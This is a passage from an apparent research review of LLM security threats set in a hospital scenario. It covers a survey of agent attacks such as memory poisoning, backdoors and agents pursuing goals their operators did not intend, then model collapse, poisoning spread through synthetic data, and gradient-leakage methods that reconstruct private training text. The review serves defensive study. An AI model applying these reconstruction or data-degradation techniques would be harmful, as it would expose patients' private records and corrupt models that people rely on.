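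Moia and colleagues' table counts surveys, not primary studies of each threat, so it can't show that few people study disruption experimentally. They rate the severity of threats elsewhere in their review, but the table doesn't compare those ratings with the amount of research.

### Slow attacks on AI agents

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) counts papers instead of surveys and makes a claim about severity. In this literature, an agent is an LLM system that plans over several steps, uses tools and keeps a memory. Chu collected 116 papers on agent security, dating from January 2021 to April 2026, and placed each in a grid of seven layers and four time scales.

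The layers run from the model's weights up to the logs and rules used to hold an agent's operators to account. The time scale is the delay between an attacker's action and the harm. In a simple prompt injection, both happen within one call to the model. Other attacks take effect later in the same session, and some, such as memory poisoning, can take effect in a later session. The slowest class, which is not tied to sessions, covers hidden behaviour planted in a model's weights that stays inactive until triggered, and gradual drift with no single harmful input.

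A paper can count in more than one cell, so the 116 papers yield 144 assignments:

| Layer | Same call | Same session | Across sessions | Not tied to sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (the model itself) | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Cognitive (planning and reasoning) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
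| Ecosystem (packages, plug-ins, model files) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Chu's main finding is that few assignments fall in the bottom right corner, where the last three layers meet the two slowest time scales. These six of the 28 cells hold 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%), compared with about 31 if the assignments were spread evenly.

The corner can also be compared with the count we would expect if layer and time scale were unrelated. The last three layers have 38 of the 144 assignments and the two slow columns have 39, so the expected count is 38 × 39 / 144, or about 10, close to the actual nine. The corner is thin because there are few papers on coordination, ecosystem and governance, and few on slow attacks. The counts give no evidence that researchers avoid the combination in particular.

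Chu coded every paper alone, and no second reader coded a sample to measure agreement. Chu acknowledges this and claims accuracy only to within one paper per cell. Errors of that size hardly matter for the corner as a whole. Even if Chu had missed half the papers that belong there, the corner would hold about 18 assignments, still far below 31. But for a cell with one paper, an error of one means the true count could be zero or two.

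One of the coding rules biases the results towards Chu's conclusion. When a paper's layer or time scale was unclear, Chu chose the lower-numbered layer (nearer the top of the table) and the faster time scale. Chu calls this conservative, but it can only move doubtful papers away from the corner of the table that turned out to be nearly empty. The rule may partly explain why Chu counted no papers on the slowest attacks on the ecosystem. For example, hidden behaviour in a downloaded model file could be classed as an attack on either the ecosystem or the model itself, and Chu lists backdoors as a threat to both.

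Chu's rule for admitting recent papers has the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller than a uniform rule would. Preprints up to the end of 2024 needed at least 20 citations. Later ones had not had time to collect that many, so Chu instead required a direct contribution to a gap area, meaning a cell that held three papers or fewer at the time. Of the 44 papers that Chu counts from January 2025 onwards, 26 came in through this exception, which favours cells with few papers. Chu reports that removing these 26 lowers the count in each cell in the corner by at most two and leaves the main finding unchanged.

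The exception that lets extra papers into thin cells is a bigger problem for claims about growth, because it would produce some growth in those cells regardless of what researchers were doing. Chu reports that papers on cross-session attacks on memory rose from three to six in the latest search, the largest gain in any cell apart from those for the model itself and the ecosystem. The number of recent papers is also uncertain. Chu gives 44 for January 2025 to April 2026 in one place, but elsewhere gives 31 for 2025 and 22 for the first four months of 2026, which makes 53.

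Chu's claim about severity has much weaker support than the counts. Chu says that attacks in the corner have the highest real-world impact, and infers that research effort falls as severity rises. Chu's examples are covert collusion between agents, long-term memory corruption, and agents that pursue goals their operators did not intend. But long-term memory corruption belongs to the memory layer, which is outside the corner, and memory's cross-session cell has more papers than any other cell in its column. Chu also does not score the cells for severity, so readers cannot calculate a correlation.

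Chu also points out that slow attacks take longest to detect. This is true almost by definition, and it is a reason to worry about them, but attacks that take long to detect don't necessarily do great harm. A ranking based on recorded attacks would look different. Chu says that tool execution has the most documented attacks on deployed agents, and it is one of the best-studied layers, with 27 assignments. But slow attacks may be under-recorded because they are hard to notice, so the record doesn't refute Chu's view either. The severity of the threats in the corner is still one author's judgement.

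Chu also reports that no benchmark in the collection tests either of the two slow classes, which would leave researchers with no standard way to tell whether defences against them are improving. As worded, this conflicts with the survey's description of BackdoorLLM as a benchmark for eight ways of planting hidden behaviour in a model, which Chu counts among the papers on the slowest attacks against the model itself. Chu may mean benchmarks that test a whole agent. The claim looks safer for attacks that cross sessions, where Chu mentions no comparable benchmark.

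The grid would cover only some of the threats to the hospital even if every number in it were right. Chu excludes the physical security of hardware and LLM safety work that does not involve agents, so a paper on recovering discharge letters from gradients would not normally qualify. Because a separate literature deals with misuse by people, Chu also leaves it out, and Moia and colleagues leave out its consequences. Chu gives denial of service little space, reasoning that agents are seldom its main target, although Zhang and colleagues list several attacks designed for agents.

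## Model collapse from training on generated text

Model collapse, which De Maio and colleagues listed among the threats that surveys neglect, can begin without an attacker. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model every year on recent discharge summaries. Doctors wrote all the summaries in the first year, but by the third year the model drafts most of them and doctors sign after a quick look. If the model tends to leave out a rare complication, the next year's training set mentions it less often, and the next model leaves it out even more often.

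*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety.

### Three sources of error

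Shumailov and colleagues name three errors that build up over the generations. Statistical approximation error, the main one, arises because any finite sample misses something. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates it with a fair die. If ten rolls produce no 2, which happens about 16% of the time, and somebody reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. If one letter in a thousand mentions a condition, a sample of 1,000 letters has a 37% chance of containing no mention of it. A model fitted perfectly to such a sample would never generate a letter mentioning the condition, and neither would its successors unless real letters came back into the training data.

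Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, no matter how much data it is trained on. For example, a single bell curve cannot match data with two separate peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best weights even with unlimited data.

### Refitting a normal distribution

A normal distribution with variance σ² shows how sampling alone can cause collapse. Draw n samples from it, estimate the mean and variance, and use the fitted distribution to draw n new samples. Then throw the old samples away and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

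σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the samples. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ², so after t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ². With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, the same loss takes about 10,000 generations.

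Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that, even with this corrected estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. A few runs with very large variance keep the average at σ² while the variance shrinks in almost all the others. After 100 generations with n = 100, a typical run (measured by the geometric mean) keeps about 36% of its variance with the corrected estimate and about 13% with the maximum-likelihood one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be judged by single runs because developers of large models can afford only one.

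By the same theorem, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this growth comes from the mean rather than from losing the tails. Each refit moves the mean a little at random, and these moves add up. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the moves get smaller as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ². So unlike the loss of variance, the unlimited growth depends on which estimate is used.

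### The experiment on Wikipedia text

In their language model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then fine-tuned the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They continued to generation nine and ran the experiment five times.

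The metric was perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction error and roughly gives the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity on held-out real text from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the degradation was minor. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping real text.

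The output deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on which part of the result one considers. The original model assigned higher probability to most of the later text than to the earlier text, which is consistent with the loss of rare material. But later generations also produced some sequences that the original model would never have produced, so the distribution gained a long tail of errors. Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity in the 2023 preprint rose at first, then fell back and levelled off. In their view, the experiment shows models producing text with no basis in the real data, but not the unlimited deterioration that the theorem describes.

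Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably contributed too. Beam search selects highly probable continuations, so it tends to discard unusual ones before the next model is trained.

### Keeping the original data

In the simplest version of the experiment, each model's output replaces the previous training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers instead keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and generated a synthetic dataset of the same size after each round. The table gives the prediction error on held-out stories after the first and fourth rounds.

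| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data kept | Round 4, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By round ten, replacement had raised the first model's error to 2.91, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 6 to 18. Replacement did far more damage at low temperature, a setting that makes the program rarely pick less probable tokens. This supports the suspicion about beam search.

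A model trained on accumulated data also sees more text in total. To check whether this explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset. Its error still rose, to 2.18 by round four, so quantity alone was not enough to prevent the increase. But they did not test a model trained on four times as much real text, so the experiment doesn't show that the synthetic stories were as useful as real ones would have been.

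They also proved a bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let E₁ be the first model's error. If each round replaces the data, the error after k rounds is kE₁. If the data accumulate, it is

E₁(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds (π²/6)E₁, or about 1.64E₁. The noise added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². The proof assumes that the original data stay in the training set for good and that every round adds the same amount. Real data can still shrink to a tiny share of the total.

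A model's output can lose variety even if its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test on a model that generates faces, accumulation kept the broad differences between faces, but details such as glasses largely disappeared and the test error rose slowly.

### Harm from a one per cent share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, even when the rest is real. Their theory also uses linear regression, but covers a single round of training on a mixture. If the model fits d numbers from N examples, a share p of which are synthetic, its error is approximately

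σ²d/N + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the data and c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real data. More examples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. The error therefore levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem, because with enough data the best weight for them is close to zero.

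The formula also implies that making 1% of the data synthetic does little harm. With p = 0.01, the floor is c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are both 1, which Dohmatob and colleagues count as very poor synthetic data, the floor matches the ordinary error only at 10,000 examples per fitted parameter. With half the data synthetic, the floor is c²/4. The result depends on c² staying fixed as the dataset grows, and better generators would lower c².

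Dohmatob and colleagues then trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories (another set of simple stories) mixed with synthetic versions of the stories. With a moderate share of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but that is a prediction from the theory.

Language models generated the text in TinyStories and BabiStories. These experiments therefore compare one model's text with another's, so they can't show how quickly the rare parts of human writing would disappear.

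### One curve, two verdicts

The two theories are compatible but use different standards for collapse. In both, synthetic data make the error level off at a value that more synthetic data cannot lower. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulation avoids collapse because the error doesn't grow forever. Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse when the model does worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, as it does here.

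Schaeffer and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement over a single graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had trained an image model on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth generation, then leveled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some define it by whether error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or rises without limit. Others define it by changes in the distribution of outputs, such as vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. Another concerns how much a model improves with additional data. A model can meet one definition while clearly failing to meet another.

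Schaeffer and colleagues then gave more weight to findings from experiments that matched how they think large developers work. They assume these developers use more computing power and data for each new model, filter the data better, and keep old text as synthetic text accumulates. On these assumptions, a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely, but models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, although the weighting is a matter of judgement and Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study.

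Their argument about timescales is weaker, because rare items can disappear long before total collapse. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of generations before every output is identical grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With about a quadrillion tokens of text available, developers could train trillions of models before that happens. But a fact expected to appear once in the next synthetic dataset has about a 37% chance of not appearing, however large that dataset is.

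### Ten generations of Python

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, brought the question into security research with a case study on code, part of a wider review of methods in 72 papers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, a coding model with about half a billion weights, on 50,000 samples of Python. The model then generated 50,000 new samples, which they used to fine-tune the next version. They repeated this for ten generations without keeping any earlier data.

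They used the first fine-tuned model, which was trained on the original samples, to measure the perplexity of each generation's output. Both the average and the spread rose over the generations, so later code was on average less probable under that model. In the Wikipedia experiment, most of the output instead became more probable under that experiment's original model. Both teams call their result collapse. The contrast might be due to differences in how they generated the samples or to differences between code and prose.

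Evertz and colleagues warn that coding assistants could gradually introduce more bugs and vulnerabilities, and that models used to find vulnerabilities could miss more of them. Both are plausible, but perplexity doesn't measure either, because code can be predictable to a model without being correct or secure, and unusual code can still work. A more direct check would be to count how many programs in each generation pass their tests and how many contain a known weakness. The results are also weak evidence about what happens when developers keep real code in the training data, because the study used the design that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found most harmful.

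### Evidence from realistic pipelines

None of the language models in these experiments has more than about half a billion weights, and the one Saint-Luc runs has 235 billion. Larger models are not necessarily safer. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that increasing the size of models and datasets can make collapse worse. Dohmatob and colleagues found that greater size can worsen or lessen collapse, depending on how much data there is relative to the model.

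Public evidence from full-scale training is still limited in 2026, and much of the year's research concerns theory or related effects. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study an idealised generator that receives a stream of examples and must learn to produce new valid ones. They add a "replay adversary" that feeds the generator's own past output back into the stream. Their positive results correspond to measures developers already use, including data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, though they write that some developers rely on "blissful ignorance" in practice. Other results show when such measures can fail.

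Other researchers study what happens when a model processes its own output without retraining. *RAG Collapse* examines how answers lose variety when the model retrieves documents it wrote itself. This could happen at the hospital once the assistant's summaries enter the record. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a fixed model repeatedly applied to its own output, and finds nothing that rules out an increase in sentence variety. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues for the view that collapse during training may be less severe under realistic conditions.

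*Break Step* (2026) links recursive training to replayed sampling noise, the reuse of the same random numbers when a model generates text. It cites a proposed fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running models, that would give each parallel sample its own random seed. An ordinary software bug that makes samples share a seed could reduce the variety of the generated text.

### Could someone cause collapse deliberately?

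An attacker trying to collapse a large developer's next model would need to control a substantial share of its training data. Volume alone may not prevent this. Schaeffer and colleagues put the training set of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens and cite a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, OpenAI would have generated text equal to 1% of the training set in one or two days, but the linear theory suggests that a 1% share does almost no harm. To make up half of the enlarged dataset, an attacker would need to add another 15 trillion tokens, or about four months of OpenAI's output at the 2024 rate.

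The attacker would also have to place this text where the developer collects data and get it past filters for duplicates and poor quality. If the developer keeps its older data, the attacker has to add text faster than that data can dilute it. Some proofs that accumulating data keeps error bounded assume that the output of AI systems grows no faster than linearly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as had already accumulated.

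The motive is unclear as well. Collapse damages every model trained on the polluted text, possibly including the attacker's own. Shumailov and colleagues mention a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected text before machine writing became common, and such a developer would lose less than its rivals. Still, a campaign this large and imprecise would be a poor choice for most attackers.

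The hospital's yearly fine-tuning is an easier target because its dataset is much smaller. An employee with access to the data could delete the letters that doctors wrote, or label the assistant's drafts as human work. Nobody would need to insert a false statement. Over several years the model could get worse at describing unusual patients, and the cause would look like ordinary neglect.

Model collapse differs from data poisoning, in which an attacker usually wants a particular behaviour and may need only a few harmful examples to produce it. In collapse, every sample may be accurate and harmless on its own, and the damage comes from what the whole set leaves out. A tool that searches for suspicious samples might therefore catch poisoning but would miss collapse. Shumailov and colleagues also say that poisoning cannot fully explain collapse, because the setting is fundamentally different.

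Training on generated text can spread poisoning as well as cause model collapse. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary poisoning rarely passes from one model to the next through synthetic data, because the questions developers use to generate the data seldom touch on the poisoned topic. The paper presents an attack that embeds the harmful content in ordinary samples, so that a poisoned model may reproduce it when answering unrelated questions. The poisoning can then spread to models trained on those answers, even if their output loses no variety.

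*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) comes closest to demonstrating deliberate collapse. In it, users select which generated samples go into the next training set, and an attacker manipulates the selection to pull the models away from what users prefer. To the authors' knowledge, it is the first attack to do this. A model that drifts from users' preferences has not necessarily lost its rare cases, so deliberate collapse in that stricter sense probably remains undemonstrated.

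For now, model collapse is better described as a data-quality problem with possible security consequences than as an established attack. Those consequences would be most serious where safety depends on rare cases, as in hospitals or in software that looks for unusual vulnerabilities.

*Anchored or Drifting* (2026) uses repeated generation to audit privacy rather than to damage a model. Text that a model has memorised may persist when the model repeatedly regenerates it, while other text drifts. This difference helps an auditor work out what was in the training data.

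### Records, checks and retained text

A provenance record shows where each document came from and whether a person or a model wrote it. The hospital can easily keep such records, because its own software can log when the assistant drafts a summary. It would need a separate label for drafts that doctors edited heavily. For text from the web, Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track machine-written content at scale, and they suggest that the companies building and deploying models share information about its origin. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a generator leaves in its text, help only when the generator's operator adds them, so an attacker would use a model without one.

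Developers can also verify synthetic samples before training on them. This is easier for code, which they can run against tests, than for a discharge summary, which somebody has to compare with the patient's record. Verification removes errors but can't restore missing cases, and a checker that tends to reject unusual summaries could speed up the loss of rare conditions from the training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues, who argue that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification. Dohmatob and colleagues knew of that work in 2024, but wrote that nobody had yet rigorously studied how well filtering prevents collapse.

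Retaining human data has the best experimental support. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest developers already hold large collections of older text, so they need no special effort to preserve it. But old text goes out of date. Letters from 2022 would preserve the hospital model's performance on rare diseases, but they contain nothing about a drug approved in 2026. Doctors would still need to write some new summaries themselves, and the hospital should probably choose unusual patients for these instead of a random sample.

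Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers who train on synthetic data report its share of the training data, compare its distribution with that of the real data, and watch for deterioration across generations. Average error is a poor warning sign because it can stay steady while performance on rare cases gets worse. A fixed test set of rare cases written by people would be more useful.

### The amount of research in 2026

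Model collapse is no longer under-studied, judging by the number of primary studies. Schaeffer and colleagues found 28 papers to annotate by March 2025, while De Maio and colleagues cited six later that year. At least nine more on collapse or closely related effects appeared between March and October 2026, including a review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), and a proposed remedy, *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026). Most of this work belongs to machine-learning theory and the study of training data, which helps explain how a security survey could miss it. Far fewer papers involve an attacker, and the adversary that Racca and colleagues describe is a mathematical device for testing the worst case.

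## Leakage of private text through training gradients

In gradient leakage, an attacker reconstructs private text from training updates. In each round of the three hospitals' joint fine-tuning, the server sends each hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains on its own letters and returns an update, and the server averages the updates to get the next set of weights.

Under FedSGD, a hospital's update is one gradient computed on one batch of letters. Under FedAvg, the hospital takes many small training steps and sends the total change in the weights. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of gradient leakage, objects that attack papers often assume FedSGD with all of a participant's data in a single batch, while practical systems use FedAvg.

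### Who sees the gradients

The server operator sees each hospital's update separately. Most researchers assume this operator is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the training correctly and only analyses the updates it receives. A malicious operator alters the model before sending it out so that the updates contain more usable information. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) describes a third kind of attacker, an intruder on a participant's own computer, who can read the update before it leaves, or the gradient of a single example before the program combines it with others.

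The hospitals can also attack each other, because each receives the weights before and after every round. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, have a participant divide the change in weights by the step size, which gives the average gradient G. The participant then removes its own gradient. With c participants, what remains is

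R = (cG − G_own)/(c − 1),

the average gradient of all the others. With three hospitals, R mixes the gradients of two. If only two hospitals took part, R would be the other hospital's gradient exactly.

### Why a gradient contains its input

Language models consist largely of linear layers. Such a layer takes a vector x and computes y = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers called the bias. Let δ be the error signal, the list of numbers ∂L/∂yᵢ saying how the error L changes with each output. Since yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, the chain rule gives

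∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ.

The weight gradient is therefore the outer product δxᵀ. Each of its rows is x multiplied by one entry of δ, and the bias gradient is δ itself. Dividing a row by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives x, as long as that entry isn't zero. For example, if x = (2, 5) and δ = (3, −1), the rows are (6, 15) and (−2, −5), and dividing the first row by 3 gives (2, 5).

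For a batch of inputs x₁, …, x_B, the gradient is the sum Σ δₖxₖᵀ, and the same division returns only a weighted mixture of the inputs. But each row of the gradient still lies in the inputs' span, which has at most B dimensions. If B is smaller than the length of x and the error signals are linearly independent, the rows span exactly that space. An attacker can then test whether a guessed vector was in the batch by checking whether it lies in the span, since an unrelated vector almost certainly doesn't. Once B reaches the length of x, the rows usually span the full input space, so every guess passes the test.

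Each token enters a language model's first attention layer as its own vector, so B is the number of tokens. The vector's length is the model's width, or hidden dimension, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Text also has a weakness that images lack, because an attacker can test every token in the model's vocabulary, which has only about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2.

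Text leaks even more directly from models that keep separate embedding tables for input and output tokens. In these models, only the input rows for tokens that occur in the text get a nonzero gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 866 of the 921 distinct tokens in a batch from one such model's gradients, with no false positives. This gives the attacker a list of tokens but not their order.

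### From approximate to exact recovery

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the method now known as gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They started with random vectors in place of the words, computed the gradient these vectors would produce, and measured its squared distance from the real gradient. They adjusted the vectors to reduce this distance, then replaced each one with the nearest token in the vocabulary. On BERT, an early Google language model, the method recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website within 30 rounds of adjustment. These three examples, on a model with random weights, show that gradients can leak text, but they don't establish how often text can be recovered.

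Gradient matching recovers words more easily than their order, because two arrangements of the same words can produce similar gradients. In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) therefore alternated between adjusting the vectors and reordering the tokens, using GPT-2 to judge which order read most like natural text. Working on BERT with one sentence of five to nine words at a time, they recovered about 90% of the words and 52% of adjacent word pairs, compared with 79% and 10% for TAG, an earlier method. With four sentences in a batch, LAMP recovered 66% of the words and 22% of the pairs. On film reviews of 14 to 27 words, also in batches of four, it recovered only 4% of the pairs. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows each sentence's length and label, though an attacker who doesn't could try the possible values.

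*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) replaced matching with the span test. The attack embeds every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text and keeps those that lie within a small distance of the span of the first attention layer's gradient. It then builds sentences one token at a time, checking each extension against the second attention layer's gradient. This works well on models such as GPT-2, in which a token's internal values depend only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can confirm the start of a sentence without knowing the rest. In one batch of 32 sentences, the first test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

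The table gives the share of words that Petrov and colleagues recovered from film reviews.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | Llama 2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 98% | 100% |
| 64 | 3% | 98% |
| 128 | 0% | 99.7% |

The attack fails suddenly on GPT-2, as the algebra predicts, because sixty-four reviews contain roughly 900 to 1,700 words, more than the model's width. Larger models tend to be wider, and wider models leak more at the same batch size. Long texts can leak too. The attack perfectly recovered 512-token extracts from European human rights cases when it processed them one at a time. At a width of 4,096, seven 512-token discharge letters would stay below the limit, and eight would reach it.

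BERT is harder to attack this way because each token's values depend on the whole sentence, so the attacker must search through complete sentences. Petrov and colleagues recovered 37% of the words with eight film reviews in a batch.

### Training only a small part of the model

Most hospitals would probably adapt a large model with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. In LoRA, the best-known version, a layer computes Wx + BAx, where only A and B change and A has r rows. The rows of A's gradient are still combinations of the inputs, but there are only r of them, so they span at most r dimensions. The limit on the span test therefore drops from the model's width to r.

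Petrov and colleagues still recovered 94–95% of the text from Llama 2 with r = 256. In *ReCIT*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) used r = 64, a rank at which a single discharge letter would normally exceed the limit. They found that the older attacks recovered little personal information such as phone numbers, so they changed the threat model. Their attacker trains the pre-trained model on invented personal notes, so that it memorises such details readily, and then supplies it to the victim. When the victim's update arrives, the attacker uses a span test to pick out names, types of personal data and a few keywords, works out which belong together, and has GPT-4o turn them into a sentence. The attacker then adds the update to the model and has it complete the sentence with the private number.

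With one example per batch, Xie and colleagues extracted about half of the private numbers from Bloomz-3B, a model with three billion weights. This result deserves some caution because GPT-4o wrote the private records in the test, and the reconstructed sentence only has to contain the right name and type of data. Hospital letters are longer and messier than these records. Xie and colleagues describe the attack as effective across batch sizes, but *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), in a version updated after the attack appeared, reports that extraction fell steadily as the batch grew from 2 to 16 to 128, on all three datasets and with all four fine-tuning methods.

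The tampering also exposes the attacker to detection. Du and colleagues consider malicious servers unrealistic because participants can spot strange layers or large changes in the weights. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's weights before local training starts, and argues that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat. Xie and colleagues' attack is harder to notice because it does not change the architecture. Still, hospitals that start from a public model can detect changes by comparing the file they receive with the publisher's original, unless the publisher is the attacker.

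*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Guler, 2026) also assumes a server that tampers with this kind of fine-tuning. With r as low as 4, it recovers four tokens from each layer's gradient, and it can combine layers to recover more. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) attacks adapters, small trainable modules inserted between frozen layers, using gradients from the embedding and the first layer. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports better recovery than earlier attacks across several kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A small r makes exact recovery harder, but relying on it as a defence would be unwise.

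### Larger batches and many local steps

Du and colleagues conclude that gradient leakage is "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", but they experimented on images and mostly tested gradient matching by an honest-but-curious server. Their statement that the threat to language models is limited appeared in a paper first posted in April 2024, a month before *DAGER*.

Their finding on local training carries over poorly to text. With eight small images, their reconstruction error rose from 0.005 after one local update to 0.117 after four, and they count anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. On text, Balunović and colleagues recovered 66.5% of the words after four training steps on one sentence each, almost the same as from a single batch of four sentences. They attribute this to the small steps used in fine-tuning a language model, which hardly change the weights between updates.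 Petrov and colleagues had the participant make ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four, or 40 updates, and still recovered 95% of the words. A learning rate five times as high reduced this to 84%.

Du and colleagues also found that attacks on images succeed only early in training. The text experiments again gave a different result. GPT-2 leaked 98% of the words in a batch of 32 reviews before fine-tuning and 96% after two passes. Hospitals start from a model that somebody else has already trained, but they can't rely on that to protect text. Du and colleagues' image reconstructions also lost details, with a clock visible but not the time it showed. Text does not lose details in this way. The span test treats all tokens alike, so below the limit it should recover a drug dose as easily as a common word.

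The limit on batch size does carry over, and it may be the hospitals' best protection. Du and colleagues note that participants often hold thousands or tens of thousands of examples. If a hospital trains on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens before sending anything, its update combines five million tokens, over 1,200 times the width of Llama 2 7B. The experiments used far less text per update. Du and colleagues could therefore be right about a hospital that sends one update after a night of training, but because of the amount of text, not the number of steps. A hospital that sends an update after every small batch would be far more exposed.

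### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the participants' updates without seeing any single one. The server then sees roughly what a curious participant would see, so the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, in which the attacker is a participant, is a useful guide to how much protection to expect.

Their method starts from the list of tokens and builds candidate sentences that fit both the gradient and ordinary English. It then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and accepts the candidate only if that gradient appears in the mixture at a consistent strength. It subtracts the gradients of accepted sentences to make fainter ones detectable, then repeats the process. Shrikanth and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model of width 768, by mixing 32 sentences from each of four participants,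 a total of 2,048 tokens. They recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, 51 in the first pass and 49 through repeated subtraction.

Averaging alone is therefore not enough, although averaging over more sentences helps. With 512 sentences, recovery fell to 41–43%, and with still larger mixtures it approached zero. The 100% precision reported in the abstract doesn't hold for long sentences. On emails, a fifth of the accepted sentences were wrong at a maximum length of 64 tokens, and a third at 96. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, and a reduced version for other models is less precise.

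Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests, even those with fewer tokens than the model's width. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores that Petrov and colleagues published, though the scoring may partly explain the difference. When a model trains on predicting the next token, the last token of a sentence is never an input, so the span test cannot find it. An attack that recovers everything but the final full stop would score almost 100% on words and zero on complete sentences. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reports better recovery from mixed gradients than earlier attacks, especially with long texts and large batches, but its method also scored zero in the comparison.

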